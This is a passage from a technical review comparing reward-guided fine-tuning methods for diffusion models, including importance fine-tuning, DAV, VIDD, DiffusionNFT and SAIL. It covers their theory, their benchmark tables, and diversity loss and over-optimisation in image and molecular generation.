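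The algorithm can add this up while it generates the image. Denker and colleagues say this takes no extra computation, which is true if fine-tuning trains a separate correction network. With a LoRA adapter, computing d_i takes a second evaluation at each step with the adapter switched off.

When training is perfect, the path ratio depends only on the finished image and equals p_0(x)/p_k(x). With an imperfect network, different paths to the same image can have different ratios. These ratios still average to p_0(x)/p_k(x), but their variation adds noise to the selection.

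### The three steps and the descent theorem

Each round has three steps:

1. Generate images from the current model and record the log ratio for each path.
2. Accept each image with probability min(1, weight/c), where the weight is exp(r/α) times the path ratio.
3. Fine-tune the model on the accepted images with the ordinary denoising loss.

The constant c keeps uneven weights from causing too many rejections. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a sample weighted by exp(r/α) is about as informative as an equally weighted sample exp(−(s/α)²) times its size. That factor is 37% when α = s, but only 1.8% when α = s/2. Accepting images in proportion to their weights would then reject nearly all of them. Denker and colleagues choose c to accept a fixed share of images, usually between 10% and 60%. They accept every image whose weight exceeds c, so one round moves the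 model only part of the way to a demanding target.

Their descent theorem concerns the quantity

F(P) = KL(P‖P_0) − (average reward)/α

where P and P_0 are the current and original distributions over whole denoising paths. The same algebra that shows why the tilted distribution is optimal gives F(P) = KL(P‖P*) − log Z, where P* is the target distribution over paths. A lower F therefore means a model closer to the target. The theorem proves that F never rises from one round to the next.

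The proof treats selection and training separately. Selection lowers F, or leaves it unchanged, because it favours paths that are too rare under the current model. Training then discards the accepted paths and teaches the model to reach their final images from fresh noise. This can't raise F, because the KL divergence between two distributions of images is never larger than the one between the distributions of paths that produced them.

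The theorem alone doesn't prove that the loop reaches its target, because a quantity that never rises can still stall. But with perfect training and a fixed acceptance share below 100%, the loop can stop only at the target. Under these conditions, the distribution stays the same only if every image has the same chance of acceptance, which requires equal weights.

Small experiments support this. On a two-dimensional problem with 25 clusters of points and a known target, the distance to the target fell steadily over ten rounds. Temperature also had the expected effect on a model of handwritten digits. When the reward favoured the digit 2, the share of correct digits was 17% at a temperature of 10 and 98.5% at 1. At 0.01 it was 99.0%, but diversity collapsed.

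### Approximations for Stable Diffusion

Denker and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, training a separate LoRA adapter for each prompt. In each of 25 rounds, they generated 128 images and accepted about 10% of them. Training drew its batches from a buffer of 64 accepted images, in which new images replaced the oldest. They preferred this to discarding images at random because it converged faster, but they extend the descent theorem only to a buffer with random discarding.

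They also added a penalty of 2.5 times the squared difference between the new and the original predictions, so the method that corrects the target also uses a distance penalty in practice. As written, the combined loss is lowest when the network makes only 1/3.5, or 29%, of the change that training on the accepted images without the penalty would produce. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, training would settle at 29% of the intended shift even with exact importance weights.

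Using classifier-free guidance also departs from the theory, which describes sampling without it. The final images use a guidance scale of 5.0. At Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, the fine-tuned model can produce oversaturated images. Lowering the scale made the images look more natural, so the oversaturation was at least partly reversible without retraining.

### Results on three prompts

The table gives the mean ImageReward of 100 images, followed by their diversity (one minus the similarity of their CLIP encodings). Adjoint Matching fine-tunes using the gradient of the reward model, and here it trains the whole network.

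| Method | "A green colored rabbit." | "Two roses in a vase." | "Two dogs in the park." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.207 / 0.154 | 1.130 / 0.108 | 0.518 / 0.193 |
| Best-of-6 | 1.334 / 0.149 | 1.619 / 0.121 | 0.970 / 0.161 |
| Particle search, 6 particles | 1.207 / 0.147 | 1.645 / 0.108 | 0.985 / 0.139 |
| DPOK | 1.621 / 0.065 | 1.592 / 0.106 | 1.013 / 0.144 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1.706 / 0.050 | 1.504 / 0.088 | 1.325 / 0.132 |
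| Importance fine-tuning | 1.462 / 0.051 | 1.534 / 0.077 | 1.010 / 0.120 |

By these figures, importance fine-tuning retained 108% of the gain from best-of-6 search for the rabbit, 83% for the roses and 109% for the dogs. Compared with particle search, it retained 118%, 78% and 105%. These percentages are high, but each model went through 25 rounds of fairly strict selection on the one prompt it was tested on, so they don't show whether any of the gain carried over to new prompts. With only 100 images per figure, differences of several percentage points could be due to chance.

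Best-of-6 search kept 97% of the original diversity on the rabbit prompt, while importance fine-tuning kept 33%. Denker and colleagues call the diversity of importance fine-tuning comparable to DPOK's, but it was lower on all three prompts. Diversity also fell during training, which they attribute to LoRA. Some of this fall may be intended, because a strongly tilted distribution is less varied.

Importance fine-tuning for a single prompt took about 7 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. DPOK took 28 hours and 34 gigabytes on an A100, and Adjoint Matching took 4 hours and 36 gigabytes. Importance fine-tuning generated 3,200 images per prompt, while best-of-6 discards five images per request. Counting only image generation, fine-tuning therefore breaks even after 640 requests for the same prompt.

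### Penalising movement or correcting the target

The distance penalty is simpler to use. It needs one extra prediction from the original network per training example and works with any sampler, including deterministic ones. Its weights can also stay fairly even, because the loop can take many small steps. With τ = 0.1 and CLIP scores that vary by 3 points, a weighted sample is about 91% as informative as an unweighted one. Importance weights need a sampler that adds noise and a record of every path. They become very uneven when the model is far from the target, though in principle they even out as it gets closer.

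The two methods also limit different kinds of change. The tilted distribution that importance weights target gives no probability to images the original model could never make. The distance penalty depends only on how far predictions move, so a new flaw can incur little penalty if it requires only a small change. Neither method corrects the reward, but importance weights apply a reward error once rather than in every round. In the earlier example of oversaturated images, importance weights with a temperature of 1 would keep the share of these images at 3.3%, while ten rounds of plain weighting would raise it to 75%. Importance weights with a temperature of 0.1 would also raise it to 75%, so this protection depends on choosing a moderate temperature.

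A reward curve levels off at such a target because the loop has reached the balance between reward and KL divergence that the developer chose. More rounds add nothing, but this is not saturation in the usual sense, since the model's images still differ in reward and search could still find better ones. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-4 would raise the reward as much on the finished model as on the original.

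A developer can check whether this happened by generating a large sample from the original model and averaging its rewards with weights of exp(r/α), which estimates the target's mean reward. A model whose mean reward levels off near this estimate has converged, while one that levels off well below it has stalled, perhaps because of imperfect training or an added penalty. The estimate is reliable only for moderate temperatures, since otherwise a few images dominate the average. Denker and colleagues don't list a temperature in their settings for Stable Diffusion, so their results can't be checked this way. ORW-CFM-W2 has no target that can be calculated in advance. Its developers recommend starting with a small penalty and adjusting it until the balance of reward and diversity is acceptable.

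## Distilling particle search into the weights: DAV

Distance penalties and importance weights change what a model learns from its images, but the images still come from ordinary sampling. A developer can also get better images to train on by searching during denoising. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DAV that does this. In each round, DAV searches with the current model and then trains the model on the results, so the next search uses an improved model. This is close to the original Hex program, in which a tree search and a network improved each other in turn.

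Lee, Kim and colleagues believe DAV is the first method to apply such self-training to aligning diffusion models. RAFT had trained Stable Diffusion on its own best images two years earlier, so the new part of DAV is the search during denoising.

### Choosing among next steps

DAV builds each image separately. Let t count the denoising steps that remain, from 50 down to 1, and let x̂₀(x_t) be the network's preview of the finished image from the unfinished image x_t. To choose the next state, DAV takes three steps:

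1. Draw M candidates from the model's usual Gaussian, after shifting its mean by (σ_t²/α)·γ^(t−1)·∇r(x̂₀(x_t)). This is the direction in which the reward of the preview rises.
2. Give each candidate a weight of exp(γ^(t−1)·r(x̂₀(x_{t−1}))/α), multiplied by an importance-weight correction for the shifted mean.
3. Keep one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and discard the rest.

Here σ_t is the size of the noise at that step and α is the temperature. If the reward model has no usable gradient, DAV leaves the mean unchanged and relies on the weights alone. The correction cancels only the shift made in step 1. Unlike the weights in Denker and colleagues' method, it does not cancel the changes from earlier rounds.

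The factor γ, set to 0.9, weakens selection in the early steps, when previews are unreliable. With α = 0.005, a candidate whose preview scores 0.1 points higher gets 1.12 times the weight at the first step, 4.2 times at the 25th, and almost 500 million times at the last. Weak early selection is a drawback if the reward depends on composition, which takes shape early. But when Lee, Kim and colleagues raised γ to 0.95, which makes selection at the first step about 14 times as strong, the model over-optimised.

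In DAV, candidates compete only with others drawn from the same unfinished image, so every starting noise leads to one finished image. This prevents the loss of variety that can occur in ordinary particle search, where one promising image can be copied until it fills the batch.

### Learning the moves of the search

RAFT and GRAFT keep the winning images and forget how the model reached them. DAV trains on the whole path, with the loss

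L(θ) = average over searched paths of Σ −log p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t)

Each term is, up to a constant, the squared distance between the state the search chose and the mean the network predicts, divided by 2σ_t². The network therefore learns where the search tends to go from each state.

In principle, this distillation can lose very little. A single step is small enough that the reward is roughly linear over it, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its spread, so a network that predicts only the mean can represent the result. In practice, errors in the previews and in the fit add up over 50 steps.

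The name of the method comes from treating a high reward as an event, "success", whose probability for a given path is proportional to exp(r/α). For any distribution η over paths, and up to a constant,

log p_θ(success) = [average reward under η/α − KL(η‖p_θ)] + KL(η‖η*)

where η* is the current model's distribution over paths, tilted by exp(r/α). The search, or E-step, brings η close to η* and so shrinks the last term. Training, or the M-step, holds η fixed and reduces KL(η‖p_θ), which raises the bracket. If both steps were exact, the probability of success could never fall. That probability is proportional to the model's average of exp(r/α), the same kind of quantity that Ferbach and colleagues proved never falls under repeated curation.

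Both steps are approximate here because the search uses four candidates and imperfect previews, and each round makes only one gradient update. Lee, Kim and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that the bracket rises in every round, although it rose consistently in their runs.

### What the forward KL protects

KL(η‖p_θ) is the forward divergence, which reward-weighted training also minimises. Suppose the search returns sitting cats and running cats equally often. A model that learns only the sitting cats has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL, KL(p_θ‖η), is 0.69. A second model makes both kinds equally often, but 20% of its output is mediocre images that the search never returns. Its forward KL is 0.22 and its reverse KL is infinite. The forward KL therefore favours the second model, which keeps both kinds of good image.

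This protects variety within a round but not across rounds. Each search tilts the latest model again, so the tilts compound, as in plain online weighting. Running cats would gradually disappear if they scored even slightly lower than sitting cats. DAV's objective has no reward for diversity and no penalty for distance from the original model.

The DAV-KL variant adds the penalty λ·KL(p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t)‖p₀(x_{t−1}|x_t)), where p₀ is the original model. When both models use the same noise variance, this penalty is proportional to the squared difference between their predicted means, much like the distance penalty in ORW-CFM-W2. It pulls harder as the model moves away from the original. If each search shifts the mean by δ, the pull balances the search at a distance of δ/λ, whereas plain DAV has no such balance point. At the setting used, λ = 0.01, this distance is 100δ.

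### Forty animal prompts

The image experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, using a rank-4 LoRA adapter and an aesthetic predictor as the reward. DAV ran for 100 rounds, which the paper calls epochs. Each figure below is the mean of three runs with 32 images per prompt. Training did not use ImageReward. Diversity is the average LPIPS over the whole set of images, where LPIPS is a distance between images based on a neural network's features.

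| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAS (search on the original model) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV with search added | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL with search added | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

DRaFT sends the gradient of the reward back through the last denoising step into the network. DAS is a particle search that needs no training.

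DAV reached a much higher aesthetic score than DDPO and DRaFT without their collapse in ImageReward. The sample images from DDPO and DRaFT also have repetitive backgrounds, unlike DAV's. Lee, Kim and colleagues tracked DDPO for longer than its table row suggests. Between 100 and 400 rounds, its aesthetic score rose from 6.08 to 6.84 while ImageReward fell from 0.96 to 0.28. After another 100 rounds, the aesthetic score was 6.82 and ImageReward was −0.44.

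DAV's own results are less clear. Search on the original model raised both the aesthetic score and ImageReward. The DAV-trained model scored 0.82 aesthetic points higher than that search but had a lower ImageReward. Adding search to the trained model raised the aesthetic score by another 1.14 points without improving ImageReward. These last two gains look like mild over-optimisation, but ImageReward varied so much between DAV's three runs (a standard deviation of 0.21) that the small differences are weak evidence. DAV-KL scored about one aesthetic point lower than DAV and had the best ImageReward of the trained models. ImageReward is also only a partial check on artifacts, as Hong and colleagues' image pairs showed.

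Search alone left diversity at 0.65, so the loss occurred during training. DAV kept 82% of the original diversity, and DAV-KL kept 89%. Searching again with the trained models did not recover any of the lost diversity.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from selection. In the aesthetic experiment, the reward gradient pushes every candidate towards a higher score before selection. Changing the number of candidates had only a limited effect, and DAV-KL scored slightly higher with two candidates (7.11) than with four (6.99). Large numbers of candidates could even lower ImageReward and the CLIP score. The gradient probably produced most of the improvement, which also means that best-of-n's limit on how fast a flaw can spread doesn't apply.

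Selection can work without the gradient, at least for a simple reward. When the reward was how well or how badly the image file compresses, DAV-KL selected from 16 candidates per step without using the gradient. After six rounds, it substantially outperformed 100 rounds of DDPO, using 14.3 GPU-hours instead of 28.7. However, compressibility is an odd test of quality, and the trained model's images kept little more than the core parts of the animals.

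DAV's aesthetic run took 82.4 GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards for only 40 prompts, compared with 1.7 for DRaFT. Lee, Kim and colleagues report no scores on new prompts, so it is unclear whether the model learned a look that suits any subject or only the animals it was trained on.

### How much of the gain is in the weights

DAV training and search at generation time together raised the aesthetic score by 3.78 points. Without search, the trained model's gain was 2.64 points, so the weights account for 70% of the combined gain. For DAV-KL, the combined gain was 3.26 points, of which 1.59, or 49%, remained without search.

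Retention is measured against search on the original model, so these percentages are not retention. The only such search in the table is DAS, which gained 1.82 points. DAV retained 145% of that gain and DAV-KL 87%. The comparison is rough because DAS is a different algorithm from DAV's own search. Retention can exceed 100% because the model was fine-tuned on the results of 100 rounds of search.

DAV-KL's share in the weights is lower partly because search still adds 1.67 points to it, compared with 1.14 for DAV, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. The penalty limits how far training can move the model toward images that search can still reach. By this measure, search was still finding improvements for both models to imitate after 100 rounds, though DAV's ImageReward scores give little reason to want more of them from that model.

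The noise hypernetworks of Eyring and colleagues store the benefit of search outside the generator. The generator denoises exactly as before, so this approach can only steer towards images the original model could already make.

### Without fresh search, the score did not rise

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the loop. One kept training on samples from the first model's search and never searched with the updated model. The other sampled from the current model without search and weighted the paths by the exponential of their reward. Neither version raised the aesthetic score or the bracket that should grow according to the theory.

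The first version predictably did worse than DAV, because its target is a single tilt of the original model and even a perfect student would only match the first search. But a student that learned even part of that search should have scored above 5.40, since GRAFT improved Stable Diffusion 2 with a single round of training. The complete failure therefore suggests that the student fit its target poorly in this set-up, as well as that fresh search is valuable. There were few updates, and each searched move is small compared with the noise added at the same step.

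The second version's temperature may have been too low. If it used the same α = 0.005 as DAV, a path whose image scored 0.1 points higher than another's would get almost 500 million times the weight, and one image would dominate each batch. DAV can use such a low temperature because its search applies the reward gradually and it trains on every finished path equally. The result is good evidence against extreme weights on samples drawn without search, but not against the moderate weights that worked elsewhere. A third version, with the gradient but only one candidate per step, would have shown how much the choice between candidates contributed.

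Making more than one update per round raised the reward, but making too many lowered ImageReward, the CLIP score and diversity, because a model that fits the search results more closely also learns the search's errors.

### VIDD: which states to train on, and how often to renew the teacher

Training on paths, unlike training on finished images, requires choosing which unfinished states the model learns from. DAV uses only the states that its search passes through. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents VIDD, a method for designing proteins, DNA and small molecules. VIDD takes some of its training paths from the original model and the rest from a teacher, which is an earlier copy of the model being trained.

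At each state on a path, the teacher draws one next state. VIDD then trains the student to make that move, with the weight

exp((v(x_{t−1}) − v(x_t))/α)

where v is the reward of the predicted finished molecule. A move that improves the prediction by one point gets 2.7 times the weight of one that leaves it unchanged, at α = 1. Because the loss compares teacher and student separately at each state, the states can come from any model.

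Using some states from the original model made the designs more diverse and often improved the overall results. The best mixture differed between tasks. Including these states probably helps the student keep learning what to do in ordinary states, including those it reaches after a mistake, and not only in states that already lead to a high reward.

VIDD replaces the teacher with the current student every K training steps, so the teacher stays fixed between replacements while the student learns from it. The table shows results for different values of K. Activity is how strongly DNA sequences are predicted to switch genes on, as scored by a second reward model not used in training. An independent classifier measures validity. The last two columns give the reward for proteins designed to bind two targets, PD-L1 and IFNAR2.

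| K | DNA activity | DNA validity | PD-L1 reward | IFNAR2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.06 | 0.000 | 0.434 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 8.28 | 0.820 | 0.698 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 7.76 | 0.047 | 0.554 | 0.231 |
| 20 | 7.71 | 0.086 | 0.190 | 0.153 |
| 50 | 7.23 | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.123 |

Renewing the teacher at every step was never best. For DNA, it raised activity from 0.14 to 7.06 while validity stayed at zero, a clear case of over-optimisation. The results are otherwise irregular, and chance differences between runs may explain much of the variation. K, the number of training steps between renewals, determines how many times the tilts can compound and also affects how well the student fits each one. Over 2,000 steps, K = 5 gives 400 successive teachers and K = 50 gives 40.

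Su and colleagues also applied best-of-n to the trained model, with n = 32 for the first three tasks below and 128 for the last. They report the same search on the original model, so we can calculate both percentages. The scores are medians.

| Task | Original | Original with search | Trained | Trained with search | Share in weights | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA activity | 0.14 | 1.30 | 8.28 | 8.40 | 99% | 702% |
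| Protein structure match | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 99% | 371% |
| Molecule docking | 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 45% | 73% |
| IFNAR2 binding | 0.118 | 0.246 | 0.509 | 0.66 | 72% | 305% |

The 99% share for DNA mostly reflects how little search still adds after training, since best-of-32 added 1.16 points before training and only 0.12 afterwards. For docking, by contrast, search added 3.0 points to the original model and still added 2.7 to the trained one, so another round of training would have had nearly as large a search gain to distill as the first.

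Results from these molecular tasks may not carry over to images, and they also vary between papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues also tested DAV on the DNA task and measured VIDD at 7.31 for activity, almost a point below the figure Su and colleagues report. DAV scored 7.71 without search and 9.24 with it, so the weights account for 83% of the combined gain. Unlike in the image experiment, adding search also improved the independent measure, validity, which rose from 0.552 to 0.920.

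### DiffusionOPSD: separating the target from the fit

A trained model may fall short of the search it imitates because of its training targets or because of how well the network learned them. Comparing final scores cannot separate these two causes. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiffusionOPSD, a method that lets a developer measure each one.

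DiffusionOPSD uses the gradient of the reward to make training targets instead of selecting images. A slowly updated copy of the student model denoises until little noise is left, then predicts the finished image, y₀. Moving y₀ up the gradient gives a target, y₊, and moving it down gives an example to avoid. The distance is at most 10% of the length of y₀. The student trains on these fixed predictions, and the copy is then moved towards the student.

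To score any prediction y made at that state, the copy of the model finishes the image from it, and the reward model scores the result. Call this score F(y). If ŷ is the student's prediction after training, then

gain built into the target = F(y₊) − F(y₀)

gain realised by the student = F(ŷ) − F(y₀)

Both gains are measured by finishing the same unfinished image with the same model, so any difference between them comes from the fit.

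Zhou and colleagues ran this check on 512 new prompts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 50 training updates. One more update gave a positive realised gain at 94.3% of the states. When they started again from pure noise, the reward rose on 93.9% of the prompts. Sending the reward gradient straight into the network gave a positive gain at 93.0% of the same states, so the separate targets make the loss easier to examine but hardly change how often an update helps.

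A positive gain can still be a small fraction of the target's gain. The targets lay about 7% of the prediction's length away from y₀, while 95% of the student's moves after one update were no longer than 1.8%, so in nearly every case the student had covered at most roughly a quarter of the distance. Zhou and colleagues report how often the realised gain was positive, but not its average size as a share of the target's gain, so the check doesn't measure how much of that gain the student retained.

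Their analysis of the update also suggests which improvements survive. Because all predictions share one set of weights, the change at a state s is approximately a mixture of the changes requested at every training state sᵢ:

change at s ≈ η · Σ K(s, sᵢ)·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the move from y₀ to the target at sᵢ, η is the step size, and K measures how strongly training at sᵢ affects the prediction at s. Moves in a common direction add up, while moves that differ from image to image partly cancel. If the formula is roughly right, it suggests why a model would retain a preference for brighter colour more easily than correct counting, which requires adding a dog to one picture and removing one from the next.

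The check also supports DAV's cautious treatment of early steps. With 28% noise remaining, the gradients of the preview's reward and the finished image's reward pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). At 90% noise, the similarity was only 0.14. DAV's shifted proposals rely on the same kind of preview, so at high noise they would often fail to improve the finished image.

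## Learning from the rejected images too: DiffusionNFT and SAIL

RAFT and GRAFT discard most of the images they generate, although those images show what the current model does badly. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on the low-reward images as well. When they left those images out, the reward collapsed almost at once. This result is hard to reconcile with those of RAFT and GRAFT, which improved Stable Diffusion using only the selected images.

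### Moving away from bad images

Each round of DiffusionNFT generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts and converts their rewards to a scale from 0 to 1:

r = ½ + ½·clip((reward − prompt average)/Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale, and clip limits values to the range −1 to 1. An average image gets r = 0.5. Zheng and colleagues treat r as the probability that an image belongs to a positive set, and 1 − r as the probability that it belongs to a negative one.

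Imagine one model trained on each set. For a noised image x_t, let v⁺ and v⁻ be their ideal predictions and v_old the prediction of the model that generated the images. Let q be the average r of the images that could have produced x_t. All the images together are a mixture of the two sets, so if v_old fits them exactly, it equals q·v⁺ + (1 − q)·v⁻. Rearranging gives

q·(v⁺ − v_old) = (1 − q)·(v_old − v⁻) = Δ

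Moving towards the good images and moving away from the bad ones therefore lead in the same direction, Δ.

DiffusionNFT doesn't train two extra models. It defines both predictions through the model in training, v_θ:

v_θ⁺ = v_old + β·(v_θ − v_old)

v_θ⁻ = v_old − β·(v_θ − v_old)

L(θ) = average of r·‖v_θ⁺ − (ε − x)‖² + (1 − r)·‖v_θ⁻ − (ε − x)‖²

With β = 1, v_θ⁺ is the new model's prediction, and v_θ⁻ is the reflection of that prediction through v_old. v_θ⁻ can fit a bad image better only if the new model moves away from that image. The loss is lowest at v_old + (2/β)·Δ, so a smaller β means a larger step. DiffusionNFT needs only finished images, which can come from any sampler.

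The model that generates the images follows the trained one gradually:

θ_old ← η·θ_old + (1 − η)·θ

By default, η is 0.001 times the round number, up to 0.5. The sampler thus moves 90% of the way to the trained model in round 100, but only 50% of the way in round 500 and each later round. Training started fast and then collapsed with η = 0, and was very slow with η = 0.9.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFR*, show that this loss amounts to a denoising loss with negative weights for bad images, plus a penalty. For β = 1 and A = 2r − 1, it equals, up to a constant,

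average of A·‖v_θ − (ε − x)‖² + (1 − A)·‖v_θ − v_old‖²

ADRPO uses the same two weights, but its penalty pulls the model towards the original model. DiffusionNFT's penalty pulls it towards a recent copy, which limits how far the model moves in one round but not over the whole run. *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) therefore classifies DiffusionNFT as an unregularised update with step size 2/β. Without a limit over the whole run, an error in the reward can compound from round to round, as it does in plain online weighting.

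### Training on the good images alone

With β = 1, removing the negative term leaves linear reward weighting, with r as the weight. In theory, removing it should change little. Perfect training would reach v⁺ without the term and v_old + 2q·(v⁺ − v_old) with it, and the two are about the same because q averages roughly one half.

Two later teams also saw positive-only training fail on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Zheng and colleagues used. When Liao and colleagues trained on PickScore with every negative weight set to zero, the model collapsed, with or without a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of itself. Training with negative weights was stable. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training collapsed with either the positive or the negative term alone.

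The theory of repeated selection predicts a different kind of collapse, in which the images become alike while their reward keeps rising. A falling reward points to a fault in training. Wan and colleagues trace it to a gap, e, between the prediction that would best fit the model's own images and the prediction the model actually makes. The gap would be zero in a perfect model. They show that each term pushes the prediction by the following amount, up to a common factor:

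- positive term: Δ + q·e
- negative term: Δ − (1 − q)·e
- both terms: 2Δ + (2q − 1)·e

The q·e part would be there even if the developer chose images at random, so it is the effect of retraining a model on its own unselected output. Such retraining damaged models in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The negative term cancels most of this part. When q = 0.6, for example, the weight on e is 60% of the weight on Δ with the positive term alone, but 10% with both terms.

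The cancellation is incomplete, and in Wan and colleagues' runs with η = 0, training eventually collapsed even with the full loss. Images from the slow sampler did not prevent collapse once they removed v_old from the training target, so the slow sampler's stabilising effect comes from the pull towards v_old. Making two updates per batch, with no slow sampler, also restored this pull. That run did not collapse for as long as they observed it, but it trained 15.2 times more slowly.

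### The comparison with Flow-GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) introduced a reinforcement-learning method for flow-matching models that, like DDPO, makes individual denoising steps more likely if they led to above-average images and less likely otherwise. Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT and with Flow-GRPO, one reward at a time, starting without classifier-free guidance.

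| Training reward | Method | Rounds | Score on that reward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 23.62 | 1.17 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 24.03 | 1.29 |

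DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. But Flow-GRPO also learns from bad images, so the speedup isn't evidence that learning from them helps. Some of the speedup also reflects Flow-GRPO's inefficiency. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat Flow-GRPO with 34.2% of the training steps on average by reusing good samples.

The GenEval score of 0.98 is far above the 0.82 that the *Keystone* search reached with the same base model. Retention can't be calculated from these two scores, because this training used GenEval's own detector to choose images and the search did not. The scores still suggest that many rounds of training can take a model well past what one search reaches.

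Learning from bad images did not prevent over-optimisation. Training on text rendering lowered the model's ImageReward, measured with guidance, from 0.85 to 0.31 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.37 with DiffusionNFT. In *Flow-GRPO*'s own tests, training on GenEval without a KL penalty lowered a separate image-quality score from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, image quality was 4.01 and the GenEval score was the same, 0.95. A bad image gets a negative weight only if the reward model gives it a low score, so training still reinforces flaws that the reward model scores highly. *ReNFT* (2026) describes a related problem, in which online training on the model's own samples narrows its output further when high rewards are concentrated in one kind of image.

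DiffusionNFT's gains also levelled off while higher rewards were still attainable. On Cosmos 3 Super, a 64-billion-parameter model, its PickScore plateaued near 24.4. Liao and colleagues' method, SIFR, also uses negative weights but adjusts the penalty to keep the model's movement within a fixed limit. SIFR passed 24.4 in about a quarter as many rounds and was still improving after 2,000 rounds.

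### Why discarding images worked for RAFT and GRAFT

A test in *Flow-GRPO* helps reconcile the results. Its baselines generated groups of 24 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One baseline fine-tuned only on the best image in each group, and its reward improved over time. Another weighted all 24 images by a softmax of their rewards and did not improve.

The table compares four experiments that trained only on good images. The selection gains are calculated for normally distributed rewards, where Z is the standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt.

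| Training on good images only | Selection gain, standard deviations | Sampler renewed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT, best of 4 | 1.03 | Never | Rose |
| *Flow-GRPO* baseline, best of 24 | 1.95 | Never, or every 40 steps | Rose |
| DiffusionNFT without its negative term | 0.68 | Every round | Collapsed |
| SIFR with positive weights only | 1.25 | Every round | Collapsed |

Strong selection probably helps, because it makes the useful part of each update larger relative to the retraining effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because SIFR's positive weights select more strongly than best-of-4 does. The number of rounds doesn't explain it either, because DiffusionNFT without negatives failed almost immediately, even though DiffusionNFT ran for many more rounds than GRAFT.

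How often the sampler is updated could explain all four results. Damage done in training cannot affect the next batch if the images come from a fixed model, but a model whose sampler is updated every round soon trains on its own damaged output. RAFT updated its sampler every round, but its main image run took only 8.4 minutes and corrected one simple fault.

DAV's success is consistent with Wan and colleagues' account, even though DAV renewed its search model for 100 rounds and raised its reward without using negatives. The gap they describe arises from adding fresh noise to finished images, as the methods in the table do, whereas DAV learned from the states its search had passed through. This explanation remains an inference, because the *Flow-GRPO* baseline compared a fixed sampler with one renewed every 40 steps, and none of these experiments extended that comparison to renewal every round.

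Discarding images also saves compute. DiffusionNFT generates an image in 10 denoising steps and then trains on it at the same 10 noise levels. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, training takes about 40 network evaluations per image, four times as many as generation. Training only on the best of every 24 images would cut the total compute for generation and training by more than three quarters. This saving is a good reason to discard the rest when running one round, or a few rounds with strong selection.

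Training on the rejected images can help even where discarding them works. In the *Flow-GRPO* comparison, online DPO, which trains on the best and worst image of each group, did better than training on the best alone. However, its training could collapse if the penalty parameter was too small. *EruDiff* (2026) includes a correction stage that uses only failed images, measured against a reference model.

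### SAIL: the model ranks its own images

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, also train on best and worst images, but without a separate reward model. They start with 50,000 human choices between images, about 6% of the 851,293 in the Pick-a-Pic v2 collection, and train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with DPO. Then they repeat four steps:

1. Generate eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
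2. Score each image with the model itself.
3. Pair the best image with the worst.
4. Mix these pairs with the human ones and train on them with DPO.

The score compares how well the current model and the original one remove noise from the image:

s(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_0(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

Here ε_0 and ε_θ are the noise predictions of the original and current models, and the average is over 10 random draws of noise and noise level. An image scores highly if training has made the model better at denoising it. DPO makes preferred images more likely than rejected ones, so after training on human choices, the score roughly estimates what people prefer.

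| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| After 50,000 human pairs | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| Round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| Round 2 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| Round 3 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| DPO on all the human pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |

None of these four scores was used to choose the training images. The three self-judged rounds added 0.161 to ImageReward, nearly twice as much as the human pairs had, and the final model beat DPO on the full collection by every measure except PickScore. The PickScore gains shrank each round, but the ImageReward gains did not. Rounds 2 and 3 used twice as many prompts as round 1, which may hide some slowing.

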